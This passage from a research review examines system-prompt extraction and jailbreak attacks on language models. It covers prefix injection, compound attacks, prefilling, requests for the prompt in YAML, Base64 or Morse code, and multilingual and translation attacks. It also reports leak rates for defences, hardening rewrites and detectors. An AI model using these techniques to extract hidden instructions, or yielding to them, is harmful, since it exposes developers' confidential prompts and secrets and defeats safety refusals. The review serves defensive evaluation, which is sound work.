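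On the open models, the defences removed some weaknesses but left the worst one. The share of attack categories that worked on Mixtral fell from 0.73 to 0.49, but the score for the best single attack fell only from 0.94 to 0.92, so the defence would barely have hindered an attacker who knew the right message.

Each defended score is an average over the 14 templates, which can hide a weak one. GPT-4-1106's score would still be 0.03 if 13 templates had stopped every attack and the last had let one attack recover 42% of the prompts (0.42 divided by 14 is 0.03). That extreme case is probably not what happened, but a developer who uses one template needs to know how that template did. An average can also hide a good template, though at most one could have blocked every attack on Llama-2-70b-chat, given its score of 0.90.

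Wang and colleagues break the results down by short, medium and long templates. In their examples, the short template is a few sentences telling the model to decline politely. The medium one also prohibits paraphrasing, claims that leaking the prompt is illegal and dictates the wording of the refusal. The long one lists dozens of suspicious words and includes imitation program code that tracks how suspicious the user seems.

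Longer templates protected better. With them, GPT-4-1106 resisted almost every attack, and GPT-3.5-1106 also improved a great deal, though the other two versions of GPT-3.5 did not benefit as much. Length itself was probably not the reason. The long example also names many more of the things an attacker might ask for, and the comparison does not separate length from content.

A later experiment on four frontier models suggests that the content of a defensive instruction matters. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the quality of the extracted text by 6.0%. An instruction that described known kinds of attack lowered it by more, but still only by 18.4%.

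### Compound attacks against defended prompts

Without a defence, combining techniques gained an attacker little. The best compound attack beat the best single-category attack on only one model, GPT-3.5-1106, by 0.88 to 0.84. With a defence, the best compound attack did better on all five of the OpenAI and Google models. On GPT-3.5-1106 it scored 0.53, while the best single-category attack scored 0.26, so a developer who tested the defended model with only single-category attacks would have underestimated the worst case by half.

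Wang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that compound attacks get around defences more easily but are harder for the model to follow. In an undefended model, the second technique has little to overcome, so adding it mostly makes the attack harder to follow.

However, Raccoon's claim that most defended models were more exposed to compound attacks than to single ones holds for the best attack but not for the average. Compounds had a higher average success rate only on Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5-1106. The averages were equal on GPT-4-1106, and compounds did worse on the other four models. The averages are also hard to compare, because each single category is represented by the best of three messages while each compound has only one, and four of the ten compounds use payload splitting, which most of the models could not follow.

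A stricter test is whether a compound beats both of the techniques it combines. Without a defence, three of the ten compounds did so on GPT-3.5-1106, and at most one did on each of the other models. With a defence, the count rose to between two and four. These defended counts are upper limits, because for each model Wang and colleagues report the template under which the most compounds beat both techniques. They also count the compounds that beat either technique, but for GPT-3.5-0125 this figure is lower than the count for both, so its meaning is unclear.

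A pair of attacks that worked on one model did not reliably work on another. In the defended tests, prefix injection combined with special case, which invents an exception to the rules, worked well on most of the OpenAI and Google models but failed on the two open models. The open models leaked most in general, so a tester might easily have assumed that a pair that worked on a GPT model would work on Llama too. Prefix injection combined with context manipulation, which makes the system prompt look finished, worked on almost all the models.

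### Where prefix injection came from

Distractor instructions worked about as well as prefix injection on undefended models, but in Raccoon's more detailed results they worked well against defended prompts only on the open models. Prefix injection stayed effective on almost all the models that leaked, with or without a defence.

The name "prefix injection" comes from research on harmful requests. Wei and colleagues devised the attack in *Jailbroken* to illustrate their idea of competing objectives. They tried 30 methods, including some controls, on 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used or collected when looking for weaknesses in their own models. They labelled the answers by hand.

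Prefix injection alone was a mediocre attack. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 7 of the 32 requests, and Claude v1.3 to none. Fifteen other methods did better on GPT-4.

To test whether the wording of the opening mattered, Wei and colleagues replaced it with "Hello!". GPT-4 then answered two of the 32 requests, compared with one without any attack. This fits their explanation that a model is unlikely to refuse after agreeing, whereas a greeting can be followed by either an answer or a refusal. But the original opening got only five more answers than "Hello!" did, on one model, so the test can't show how much of the effect depends on the exact words.

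The attack did much better in combination. One message joined prefix injection to refusal suppression and Base64 encoding. It succeeded on 56% of the requests with GPT-4 and 66% with Claude. The Claude result is the more interesting one, because we can compare it with what each part achieved separately:

| Attack on Claude v1.3 | Harmful requests answered, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 0 |
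| Refusal suppression | 5 |
| Base64 | 12 |
| All three in one message | 21 |

Even if refusal suppression and Base64 had succeeded on different requests, with no overlap, they would have accounted for only 17 together. The combination therefore succeeded on at least four requests where each of its parts had failed alone. Testing the parts one at a time would not have revealed this, although we can't tell from the figures whether the dictated opening contributed or the other two techniques would have been enough without it.

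Prefix injection was mediocre at getting models to answer harmful requests but very good at extracting prompts. One likely reason is that models resisted extraction less. Companies had trained GPT-4 and Claude extensively to refuse help with weapons or crime, whereas an undefended system prompt may give the model no reason to keep it secret. Another is that the dictated opening usually introduces the full text, so it both discourages a refusal and serves as an instruction to copy the prompt rather than summarise it.

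Rouge-L recall also gives higher scores to copied text, so the scoring could explain part of prefix injection's lead over the translation and obfuscation categories. Scoring can't explain the lead over attacks such as refusal suppression, which ask for the same English text.

### Why an opening is hard to take back

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the conversation so far and on the tokens it has already written. If $x$ is the system prompt and the user's message, the probability of an answer $y$ made up of $n$ tokens is

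$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Once the model has written an agreeable opening, it can't delete those words, and they influence every later token. It could still refuse, but in its training text, people who have just agreed to show something usually go on to show it.

Suppose, for example, that a model asked for its system prompt begins its reply by agreeing 2% of the time, and that it reveals the prompt in 90% of the replies that begin this way. The probability of a leak by this route is 0.02 × 0.9, or about 2%. If an attacker's instruction makes the model begin by agreeing 95% of the time, the probability rises to 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, even though the model is no more likely than before to reveal the prompt once it has agreed.

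In the example, the model looked safe only because it rarely started badly. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found much the same problem in real models. The paper compared safety-trained versions of Llama and Gemma with the original versions and measured how far the two differed at each point in a harmful answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, which means safety training had mostly changed how the models began their answers.

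They suggest that this comes from how companies train models. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to explain how to build a bomb and then refuse. In another stage, companies score the model's own answers, but a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a bad opening to correct.

Starting an answer with a refusal also makes the rest of it more likely to be safe. The original Llama-2-7B, with no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When Qi and colleagues forced its answers to start with an apology and the words "but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. This effect may also help Raccoon's medium-length defence template, because it tells the model exactly how to word its refusal.

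Qi and colleagues then tested prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the answer instead of asking the model to write it. Anyone can do this with an open model on their own computer, and some companies have offered it to developers as a feature. Without prefilling, Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version, answered none of the harmful requests. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. Forty tokens raised this only to 57.0%, so most of the increase came from the first five.

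As a remedy, they trained the model further on 256 examples of answers that start out harmful and then switch to a refusal. They also included ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-generated suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the settings for choosing tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

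The training made the model more resistant to the last two attacks, although it included no examples of either. A computer-generated suffix is a string that a program has optimised to make an agreeable opening likely. Varying the settings makes the model choose less predictable words, so it sometimes doesn't start with a refusal. Qi and colleagues trace both to the same dependence on the first few tokens. This is some of the better evidence that resistance can carry over between attacks with a common cause, although the suffix attack still succeeded half as often as before. None of the four attacks in the table relies on translation or encoding, so the result gives no reason to expect protection against those.

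All of this concerns refusals of harmful requests. A refusal to disclose a system prompt often comes from a defensive instruction, and may not depend on its opening words to the same degree. But prefix injection still succeeded against most of Raccoon's defended models, which suggests that many of their refusals did depend on those words.

### Whether prefix injection still works

Prefix injection succeeds only if the model agrees to write the dictated opening and then continues with what that opening introduces. Recent research helps explain the second step.

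*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested prefilling on 50 open models with harmful requests. The attacks got harmful answers from every model, often with success rates above 95%, though some models that reason before answering were more resistant. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the safety training of current models as almost entirely confined to the first few tokens, but it cites work from 2024 for this rather than a new measurement. It proposes training a model to write an assessment of the request and a decision before it answers.

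An attacker who prefills an answer writes its opening, so the model has no chance to refuse to write it. Struppek and colleagues' results therefore show that newer open models are still easily steered by an opening once it is in place, but not that a user's prompt can get them to write it. Reasoning may help, because a model that works through a request first can settle on a refusal before it starts its answer, and a dictated opening then comes too late to change that. An attacker could target the reasoning instead, and Struppek and colleagues did find that openings tailored to a particular reasoning model were more successful.

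There is less direct evidence on prompt leakage. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, built an assistant that answers questions about documents. They collected 1,000 prefix injections that extracted its system prompt, and another 3,000 messages that did so by combining prefix injection with other techniques. They kept only the messages that succeeded, because they wanted to test detectors, so the collection can't be used to calculate a success rate.

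The assistant was also easy to attack. Its system prompt contained no instruction to keep anything secret, and Gakh and Bahsi collected 1,000 plain requests that worked just as well. Their experiment shows that a dictated opening could still extract a prompt in 2025, but not that the opening overcame a refusal. Raccoon's defended tests are better evidence of that, though the models they used are now two to three years old.

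## Requests for the prompt in another format or encoding

A formatting request asks for the system prompt in another representation, such as a settings file or Morse code. It doesn't dictate the start of the answer, as prefix injection does, and it gives the model no argument for disclosing the prompt. Raccoon's definition of obfuscation covers encodings but not structured file formats. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026), from Keysight Technologies, describes LLM-EncodeGuard, a program that tests both kinds of request. It asks for a model's system prompt in one format after another and checks each answer for protected information.

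### Structured formats and encodings

A structured format arranges text so that a program can read it, and usually leaves the words as they are. An encoding changes the words themselves. Take the paint shop's prompt again: "You help customers choose paint and never discuss competitor prices." In YAML, a format for settings files, a model might write it like this:

```
task: help customers choose paint
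limit: never discuss competitor prices
```

In ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, "paint" becomes "cnvag" and no word of the prompt survives.

An output filter that searches for a particular word or password would catch the YAML version and miss the ROT13 one. But the YAML version would get past the filter that Zhang and Ippolito tested, which blocked answers that shared five consecutive words with the prompt, because each of these YAML lines shares only four. If the model had put the whole sentence on one line, the filter would have caught it.

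Sahu and colleagues sort the formats into four classes: changes to characters, structured wrappers, symbols such as Morse code, and imitations of logs and network messages. The boundaries are unclear. They list two configuration files, cron and gitignore, as structured wrappers, but seem to count at least one of them among the logs in their results. The log class had a 91% success rate on GPT-4.1-mini, while its two obvious members, HTTP headers and system logs, reached only 13% and 15%. The individual formats are therefore a better guide to which attacks succeed than the classes are.

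### How the test worked

Sahu and colleagues wrote 80 system prompts for assistants in areas such as finance, healthcare and business software. Each contained something sensitive, such as an access identifier, an internal variable or a confidential policy. They first questioned the models directly and kept only the 46 prompts that every model consistently protected. The program then took three steps with each model:

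1. It requested harmless text in each format and dropped any format that the model could not produce correctly.
2. It sent a one-sentence request for the system instruction in a named format, changing only the name from one request to the next.
3. It passed the system prompt, the request and the answer to a judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, which decided whether the answer leaked anything.

The seven target models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash, and four open models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, Phi-3.5-MoE and Granite 4.0 H-Small. None was a frontier model in 2026. Sahu and colleagues chose models that don't rely on lengthy reasoning before they answer, because such reasoning costs more and many applications do without it.

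The judge counted exact text, a fragment, a paraphrase, an encoded version, a confidential value, or anything else that could help someone reconstruct the prompt as a leak. A success rate of 90% therefore doesn't mean that the attacker obtained the secret from 90% of the prompts. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no verdict treats partial and complete disclosure alike, and that models often revealed only some rules or the prompt's structure. They compared a random sample of the verdicts with human labels, but their account of this check gives no rate of agreement.

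The test prompts differ from those of commercial chatbots, which can run to thousands of words. The example in the paper has two sentences, one giving the model a key and one forbidding it to reveal, repeat or mention it. A model can put two sentences into almost any format, but it might summarise a long prompt when asked to turn it into a settings file. On the other hand, a long prompt stays readable after several copying mistakes, whereas one wrong character can make a key useless. These success rates could therefore overstate or understate how often an attacker would obtain a whole prompt.

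### Results by format

The table gives the share of the 46 prompts that leaked from four of the models, including all three proprietary ones, before any hardening. The first seven formats normally keep the words readable, and the other six alter or replace them.

| Format | What it is | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini-2.5-flash | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAML | Settings file | 96% | 85% | 61% | 89% |
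| TOML | Settings file | 91% | 87% | 63% | 87% |
| Gitignore | List of files for a version-control program to skip | 91% | 72% | 54% | 83% |
| Cron comment | Note in a timetable of automatic tasks | 78% | 63% | 46% | 61% |
| JSON | Data file | 24% | 59% | 37% | 67% |
| Syslog | Log of system events | 15% | 7% | 20% | 63% |
| HTTP header | Lines sent along with a web request or page | 13% | 13% | 20% | 33% |
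| Leetspeak | Digits in place of similar letters | 35% | 20% | 13% | 61% |
| ROT13 | Letters moved 13 places | 30% | 4% | 17% | 24% |
| Pig Latin | Letters rearranged within words | 9% | 59% | 9% | 43% |
| Emoji | Words spelled with emoji | 9% | 13% | 2% | 20% |
| Morse code | Dots and dashes | 7% | 20% | 9% | 15% |
| Base64 | Letters, digits and a few symbols | 9% | 4% | 4% | 9% |

On every model, requests for structured formats leaked more on average than requests for encodings. The averages were 58% and 16% on GPT-4.1-mini, and 69% and 29% on Llama-3-8B. But results varied widely within each group, so the leak rate for one format did not reliably predict the rate for another. YAML and JSON can hold the same information, yet GPT-4.1-mini leaked 96% of the prompts as YAML and 24% as JSON. It leaked the most of the four models on YAML and the least on JSON, so a developer who compared them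 using only JSON requests would have picked the model most exposed to YAML requests.

One possible reason is that YAML, TOML, gitignore and cron files allow comments, which are lines of free text that programs ignore, while standard JSON and system logs do not. The model can easily put a whole prompt in a comment without fitting it into fields. Consistent with this, Sahu and colleagues found that asking for the prompt as a TOML comment worked more often than asking for plain TOML. On the three proprietary models, each of the four formats with comments also leaked more than JSON, logs or headers. Llama is a partial exception, because JSON and logs leaked slightly more than cron comments.

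The TOML comparison also shows how much a single word can change the result. Raccoon tried three messages per category and reported the best, while LLM-EncodeGuard used one fixed sentence for each format. A low score for HTTP headers may therefore mean only that the one sentence tried for that format failed.

Sahu and colleagues write that structured formats often had success rates above 90%. In the table, individual formats exceeded 90% three times, always on GPT-4.1-mini. The results by class are higher because the paper appears to count a prompt as leaked if any format in the class worked. By that measure, structured formats succeeded on 98% of the prompts with GPT-4.1-mini, 96% with GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3-8B, and 74% with Gemini-2.5-flash. These figures are closer to the practical risk because an attacker can try several formats.

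The low scores for encodings are harder to interpret because the model may have refused, or it may have tried and garbled the text. The preliminary check makes garbling a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model that can encode a harmless sample may still make mistakes with a system prompt. The judge may also have missed some encoded leaks, although word-overlap scoring would have missed nearly all of them.

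### The missing comparison with a plain request

The paper reports a 0% success rate for direct requests because Sahu and colleagues had already removed the 34 of the original 80 prompts that leaked when asked for directly on at least one model. The rate therefore doesn't show how well the models resist direct requests, which clearly worked some of the time.

The direct questions also seem to have had a different target from the formatting requests. The paper describes the baseline questions as asking for protected information, such as a confidential variable or access details, whereas the formatting requests asked for the whole system instruction. A model might refuse to give out a key when asked for it by name, but include it when asked to print all its instructions. In that case, the format would not be the only cause of the leak.

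To isolate the effect of the format, a tester would send the same sentence without it. Sahu and colleagues mention that two plain requests for the prompt, worded slightly differently, often had different outcomes across models. This suggests that plain requests for the whole prompt sometimes succeeded, so the gap between 0% and 96% probably overstates what YAML added. The differences between formats are more reliable because the YAML and JSON requests differed only in the name of the format. Apart from chance and errors by the judge, the name must account for the gap of 72 percentage points on GPT-4.1-mini.

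### Why a model converts what it won't disclose

Sahu and colleagues suggest that models often judge a request by its apparent purpose. A question about a confidential key looks like an attempt to learn a secret, whereas a request for text in TOML looks like routine conversion, which a model trained to help programmers has seen many times. The model therefore treats the system prompt as text to convert and reveals the secret along with the rest. The researchers infer this from the models' answers and leave open how a model internally weighs its system prompt against a user's request.

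This attack asks openly for the system instruction and differs from an ordinary extraction attempt only in the form of the answer. It is hard to assign to just one of the two explanations that Wei and colleagues proposed. Refusal training may have included few requests for settings files, which would be mismatched generalisation. But the model has also learned to convert text when asked, so its training in obedience competes with its training in secrecy, which would be competing objectives. Morse code and Base64 did much worse than YAML, although they should have worked better if unfamiliarity were the main cause. This favours competing objectives, provided that the low scores for encodings weren't mostly due to garbled answers.

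How models copy text may also matter. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (2024) examined attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it writes the next one, and found strong direct connections between tokens in the prompt and their copies in the answer when a model reproduced its prompt. The same few parts of the model carried these connections even when the prompt changed. A model can copy most tokens unchanged into a YAML file or a comment, but to encode the prompt in Base64 it has to write different tokens throughout. This would help explain why readable formats leaked more, even if models were equally willing to grant both kinds of request.

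The Keysight results focus on models without lengthy reasoning, and this limits them most here. If a model leaks because a request looks like routine work, one that reasons first might notice that the finished file would contain the key. It might also conclude that the conversion is harmless. The results don't show which is more likely.

### Encodings against output filters

LLM-EncodeGuard's tests had no output filter, so an attacker gained nothing by hiding the words. But in the expanded version of their study, Zhang and colleagues put the five-word filter on three more models and again asked for the prompt with symbols between the words or in a Caesar cipher. These requests recovered about 72% of the prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B, averaged over three collections, 35% from Vicuna-33B, and almost none from Alpaca-7B.

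Most of the successful attacks used the symbols, because none of the three models could apply the cipher effectively. The symbols leave every word readable and only break up the runs of words that the filter looks for, much as the short YAML fields do. The filter therefore failed against a change of layout, but was hardly tested against the cipher. Zhang and colleagues expect filters to get weaker as models get better at tasks like applying a cipher.

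A filter can decode common encodings before it searches. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which teams tried to protect or extract a secret planted in a system prompt. One team's filter looked for the secret in Base64, base32 and hexadecimal as well as in plain text. But attackers adapted to each defence. One approach had the model describe the secret character by character, so that attackers could piece it together even after a filter had altered the answer. A filter that checks a list of known encodings can't catch every such description of a short string.

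A filter and a defensive instruction might still complement each other when the secret is a planted key. YAML, TOML and gitignore leaked most in the Keysight tests, and a filter that searches for the exact key would catch it in any of these formats if the model copied it unchanged. The filter would miss a key encoded in Base64 or Morse code, but those encodings leaked much less. It would also miss a confidential policy that the model paraphrased.

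### Rewriting the system prompt

Sahu and colleagues also tested a way to harden system prompts. Before deployment, a model that can reason step by step rewrites the prompt once. The application then runs on its usual model with the new text, so nobody has to retrain anything or pay for reasoning on every request. GPT-OSS-120B, which also served as the judge, did the rewriting. It added three things:

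- rules against disclosing sensitive content exactly, partly or in a form from which someone could reconstruct it
- conditions for refusal, such as a request to transform or encode protected information
- a statement that secrecy takes priority over the user's instructions about format

In the paper's example, the two-sentence prompt becomes a short introduction followed by four numbered rules. The rules forbid the model to reveal any part of the key or acknowledge that the key exists, tell it to refuse any request that would lead it to mention the key, and override all other instructions. They don't name any format or encoding.

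The next table averages the results for the seven structured formats and the six encodings, and shows which format leaked most after the rewrite.

| Model | Structured formats, before and after | Encodings, before and after | Leakiest format after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58% → 25% | 16% → 3% | YAML, 63% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 55% → 18% | 20% → 7% | YAML, 35% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 43% → 5% | 9% → under 1% | Cron comment, 13% |
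| Llama-3-8B | 69% → 52% | 29% → 28% | Leetspeak, 65% |

The rewrite helped Gemini-2.5-flash most. On GPT-4.1-mini it nearly eliminated leaks through encodings, but requests for YAML still worked on 63% of the prompts. The success rate of JSON requests there fell from 24% to 4%, so a developer who tested the new prompt only with JSON would have thought the problem almost solved. Requests for a system log succeeded slightly more often than before, on 21% of prompts instead of 15%, though with 46 prompts that is a difference of about three.

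Llama-3-8B benefited least. Leaks through structured formats fell by about a quarter, but Pig Latin, leetspeak and ROT13 each worked on one or two more prompts than before, which may be chance. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the proprietary models improved more because of differences in safety training. But Llama-3-8B is also a small model, and it may be worse at applying a list of rules to an unusual request.

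Sahu and colleagues used the same 13 formats to test the prompts before and after the rewrite, and held none back. This would matter most if the rewriting model had seen the list, but the example suggests that it produced general rules instead. Still, the researchers already knew which kind of attack the new prompts would face, and their conditions for refusal specifically mention transforming and encoding. To find out whether the protection extends to unfamiliar formats, they would have had to finalise the rewriting method, then test it on formats they hadn't used to design it. The results therefore don't show how well the hardened prompts would resist requests for a spreadsheet, musical notation or a format that an attacker invents in the message.

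These results show even less about prefix injection or requests in other languages. The rule that secrecy overrides other instructions could plausibly help there, but a model that follows it when asked for TOML may not follow it after it has begun its answer by agreeing. A developer would also need to check the effect on ordinary users, since an assistant instructed to treat conversions as suspicious might refuse to turn a customer's own shopping list into JSON.

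## Requests made in another language or asking for a translation

A multilingual attack uses a different language from the system prompt, which is in English in most published tests. The attacker can write the request in the other language, ask for the answer in it, or do both, and each form tests a different part of a defence.

| Form | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|
| The attacker writes in another language and asks for the original text | Refusal training, and any input detector that learned mainly from English |
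| The attacker asks in English for a translation of the prompt | An output filter that looks for the original words |
| One message mixes several languages | Refusal training and input detectors, which must find the request among the other text |

If a model answers a Finnish request by reciting its English prompt, an output filter should still catch it, but the filter will probably miss a translation of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues extracted Claude's system prompts in languages other than English.

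### Translation in Raccoon and in the 363-model audit

Raccoon's translation category covers the first two forms, and its published example combines them. The message is in Spanish and tells the model to translate the preceding text into Spanish but send it in English. A model that does this returns English text, which Rouge-L recall can score, but a reply in Spanish would count as a failed attack.

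Translation almost certainly worked on Llama-2-70b-chat. Wang and colleagues report that the two open models, Llama and Mixtral, were susceptible to almost every attack category except payload splitting and few-shot prompts. On Llama, 13 of 15 categories succeeded more than half the time, so those two exceptions account for all the failures. Mixtral had two more failures, and translation could have been one of them. Only one category worked on GPT-3.5-1106, and it was more likely prefix injection or distractor instructions, the two strongest overall, than translation.

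In a much newer audit, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues got a secret code out of 300 models, including four released after they had fixed their list of 363. In 170 cases, the successful request involved a language other than English. One request, to translate the instructions into French, worked on 116 models despite the system prompt's rule against translation.

This doesn't show that French works better than other languages. The researchers tried it first and stopped testing each model once it leaked, so they tried later requests only on the models that had resisted. The leaks may also not have depended on the change of language. Another request asked for the instructions in simpler English with the code unchanged, and it worked on 67 of the models that had resisted the French one, of which there were at most 230. Some of the models that translated their instructions might therefore have leaked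 them in response to any request to rewrite them, as others did when asked for YAML.

When about 110 models were left, the researchers' AI agent tested them on its own and got the code from 59. In 50 of these cases, it had asked for a translation, a paraphrase in another language or a version adapted to a foreign market. Nine of the 50 models didn't leak the code when asked for French, but did when the agent repeated the translation request with a new language, sometimes a less common one such as Irish, Basque or Mongolian. A test in one foreign language can therefore miss a leak in another. But the researchers didn't systematically repeat attempts, so some of the nine might have leaked the code on a second request for French.

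In the final phase, 544 conversations with 52 models used translation and similar tasks, and none produced the code. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are among the 50 models that never leaked. These models also withstood the English attacks, so the result is evidence of strong general resistance, but it provides little evidence about whether that resistance varies by language.

### A programming tutor in English and Portuguese

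Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, tested defences for a tutor that helps students in Brazil learn to program. The typical attacker is a student who wants the full solution to an exercise. The test set had 480 messages in English and Brazilian Portuguese, 369 of them attacks and 111 legitimate questions. All the messages were synthetic, generated with the help of a language model and not written by real students.

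The attacks fall into six families:

- instruction override, which cancels the tutor's rules
- role hijacking, which gives the model a persona without restrictions
- format bypass, which asks for the solution as a code comment, for example, or inside a JSON file
- multi-turn escalation, which builds up to the request over several messages
- prompt exfiltration, which asks for the system prompt or other hidden instructions
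- obfuscated or encoded requests, which use Base64 or replace letters with digits

Only prompt exfiltration is prompt leakage in the sense used here. The other five mostly aim at solutions.

Maiorano compared a simple search for 30 suspicious text patterns, a filter that adds further layers of checks, and two existing products, Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard and Nvidia's toolkit NeMo Guardrails. In this test, NeMo Guardrails used GPT-4.1 to assess each message. The table includes two NeMo Guardrails settings.

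| Defence | Attacks blocked, of 369 | Legitimate questions blocked, of 111 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns only | 112 (30%) | 0 | 0.03 ms |
| Maiorano's layered filter | 198 (54%) | 0 | 2.5 ms |
| Prompt Guard | 227 (62%) | 4 (4%) | 74 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced | 369 (100%) | 18 (16%) | 1.5 s |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive | 360 (98%) | 0 | 1.7 s |

The layered filter let through 25% of the English attacks and 73% of the Portuguese ones, a difference that its overall score does not show.

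| Attack family | English attacks let through | Portuguese attacks let through |
|---|---|---|
| Role hijacking | 0% | 100% |
| Instruction override | 0% | 56% |
| Format bypass | 0% | 43% |
| Multi-turn escalation | 52% | 100% |
| Prompt exfiltration | 53% | 100% |
| Obfuscated or encoded | 60% | 42% |

The filter stopped all role hijacking in English but none in Portuguese, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the failure. For prompt exfiltration, the share of attempts caught fell from nearly half in English to zero in Portuguese. The filter caught a larger share of obfuscated attacks in Portuguese than in English, but this may be due to chance, since the overall figures imply an average of only about 27 Portuguese attacks per family.

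The cause seems to be the detector's rules. Some were in Portuguese, but 34% of the Portuguese attack patterns had no corresponding rule, and others escaped through accented letters or literal translations of English phrases. These gaps in a word list show how this kind of detector fails, not how well a model refuses in Portuguese.

NeMo Guardrails in its balanced setting blocked every attack, including those in Portuguese, though it took over a second per message. A detector that understands both languages can evidently detect attacks equally well in both, at least on these messages. Maiorano gives no breakdown by language for Prompt Guard, but *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) cites earlier research that found the original 86-million-parameter version less effective on translated queries. According to *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026), such classifiers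 struggle partly because there are few good examples of attacks in low-resource languages, those with little text available for training.

An attack that gets past the filter can still fail. Maiorano sent the 171 attacks that the layered filter had missed to a tutor running on GPT-4.1. The model provider's safety filter rejected 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. However, the program that rated the answers checked for code and solutions, and its severity scale has no level for a disclosed system prompt. A tutor that recited its rules could have been rated harmless, so this test is weak evidence about prompt leakage.

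### Refusals of harmful requests across languages

Most research on refusals in different languages concerns harmful requests, not requests for the system prompt. It is relevant because a model may learn to refuse both through similar training, but Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) caution in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* that success at jailbreaking does not establish success at prompt extraction.

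In 2023, Deng and colleagues found that chatbots gave unsafe answers about three times as often in low-resource languages, a result that *Minionese* (2026) restates. Schulhoff and colleagues noted the same year that translation seemed to work particularly well in such languages and when an attacker combined several of them. In 2024, Upadhayay and Behzadan described the "sandwich" attack, which places a harmful question in the middle of a list of harmless ones in other languages, so that the model may answer it along with the rest. SPE-LLM, a later study, extended the attack to system prompts.

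Has the gap between languages narrowed? On some models it nearly has. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports how often translated harmful requests succeeded against leading open models:

| Language | Qwen-27B | gpt-oss | Llama-70B | Olmo-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.4% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Arabic | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.4% | 13.9% |
| Basque | 0.6% | 2.4% | 5.7% | 18.2% |
| Bengali | 0.2% | 0.3% | 14.0% | 25.1% |
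| Albanian | 0.3% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 25.8% |

Qwen and gpt-oss refused almost everything in all five languages. Olmo complied more than eight times as often in Albanian as in Chinese. Llama complied most often in Bengali, and slightly less often in Albanian than in Chinese. A tester therefore can't rely on one ranking of dangerous languages for every model.

Where a gap remains, models may understand that a request is harmful but still fail to refuse it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models often answered harmful requests in lower-resource languages, even though a simple classifier could detect the harm from the models' internal activity as they read the requests. The researchers then artificially strengthened the activity pattern associated with harmfulness in high-resource languages in Qwen2.5-7B, which restored many of the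 refusals. This fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation and refines it, since the model's knowledge of what is harmful had apparently generalised further than its habit of refusing.

A low success rate can also be misleading, because the attack may have been badly translated. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that machine-translated attacks did worse in isiXhosa and isiZulu, but that success closely followed translation quality (correlations of 0.87 to 0.92). The models were probably responding to garbled requests. Human testers got harmful answers 76% of the time, compared with 60% for the machine-translated attacks, though some of that difference may come from the testers' skill in conversation as well as their better wording.

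In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), requests in Punjabi for help with illegal activity succeeded much more often when the researchers made the model answer in English. The model's apparent safety in Punjabi may have come partly from difficulty writing the language. An attacker who wants a system prompt could likewise write in one language and ask for the answer in another.

Two studies of data theft come closer to prompt leakage, and in both, English attacks often worked best. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google researchers took English attacks designed to make Gemini 2.0 reveal a passport number and translated them into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation lowered the success rate of 74% of them, especially the strongest, though it helped some weak ones. An automated search had tuned the attacks' English wording, and translation may have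 undone that tuning.

*Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG* (2026) tested systems that look up English documents before they answer. With only an output filter in place, English queries leaked names and addresses from 87.5% of the documents, German ones from 77.5% and Arabic ones from 75.0%. Each language had only 40 cases, and machine translation had damaged many of the key terms in the queries, so these results can't establish that English is more dangerous. But they count against the assumption that switching languages always helps an attacker.

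### How to compare leakage across languages

No published study appears to compare how often system prompts leak across many languages. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't make this comparison. They suggest testing every combination of model, technique and language several times, in a random or balanced order.

Such a test would start from one set of requests, and professional translators would put them into every language so that a clumsy translation couldn't pass for a refusal. For each language, the tester would vary the request and the answer separately:

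| Language of the request | Language of the answer | What a difference from the first row would show |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | (baseline) |
| Other | English | The effect of asking in another language |
| English | Other | The effect of asking for a translation |
| Other | Other | The two effects together |

A fifth condition could mix languages within the request. The tester would run all five with and without an output filter, because a translated answer gives the attacker an extra advantage only when a filter checks for the English words.

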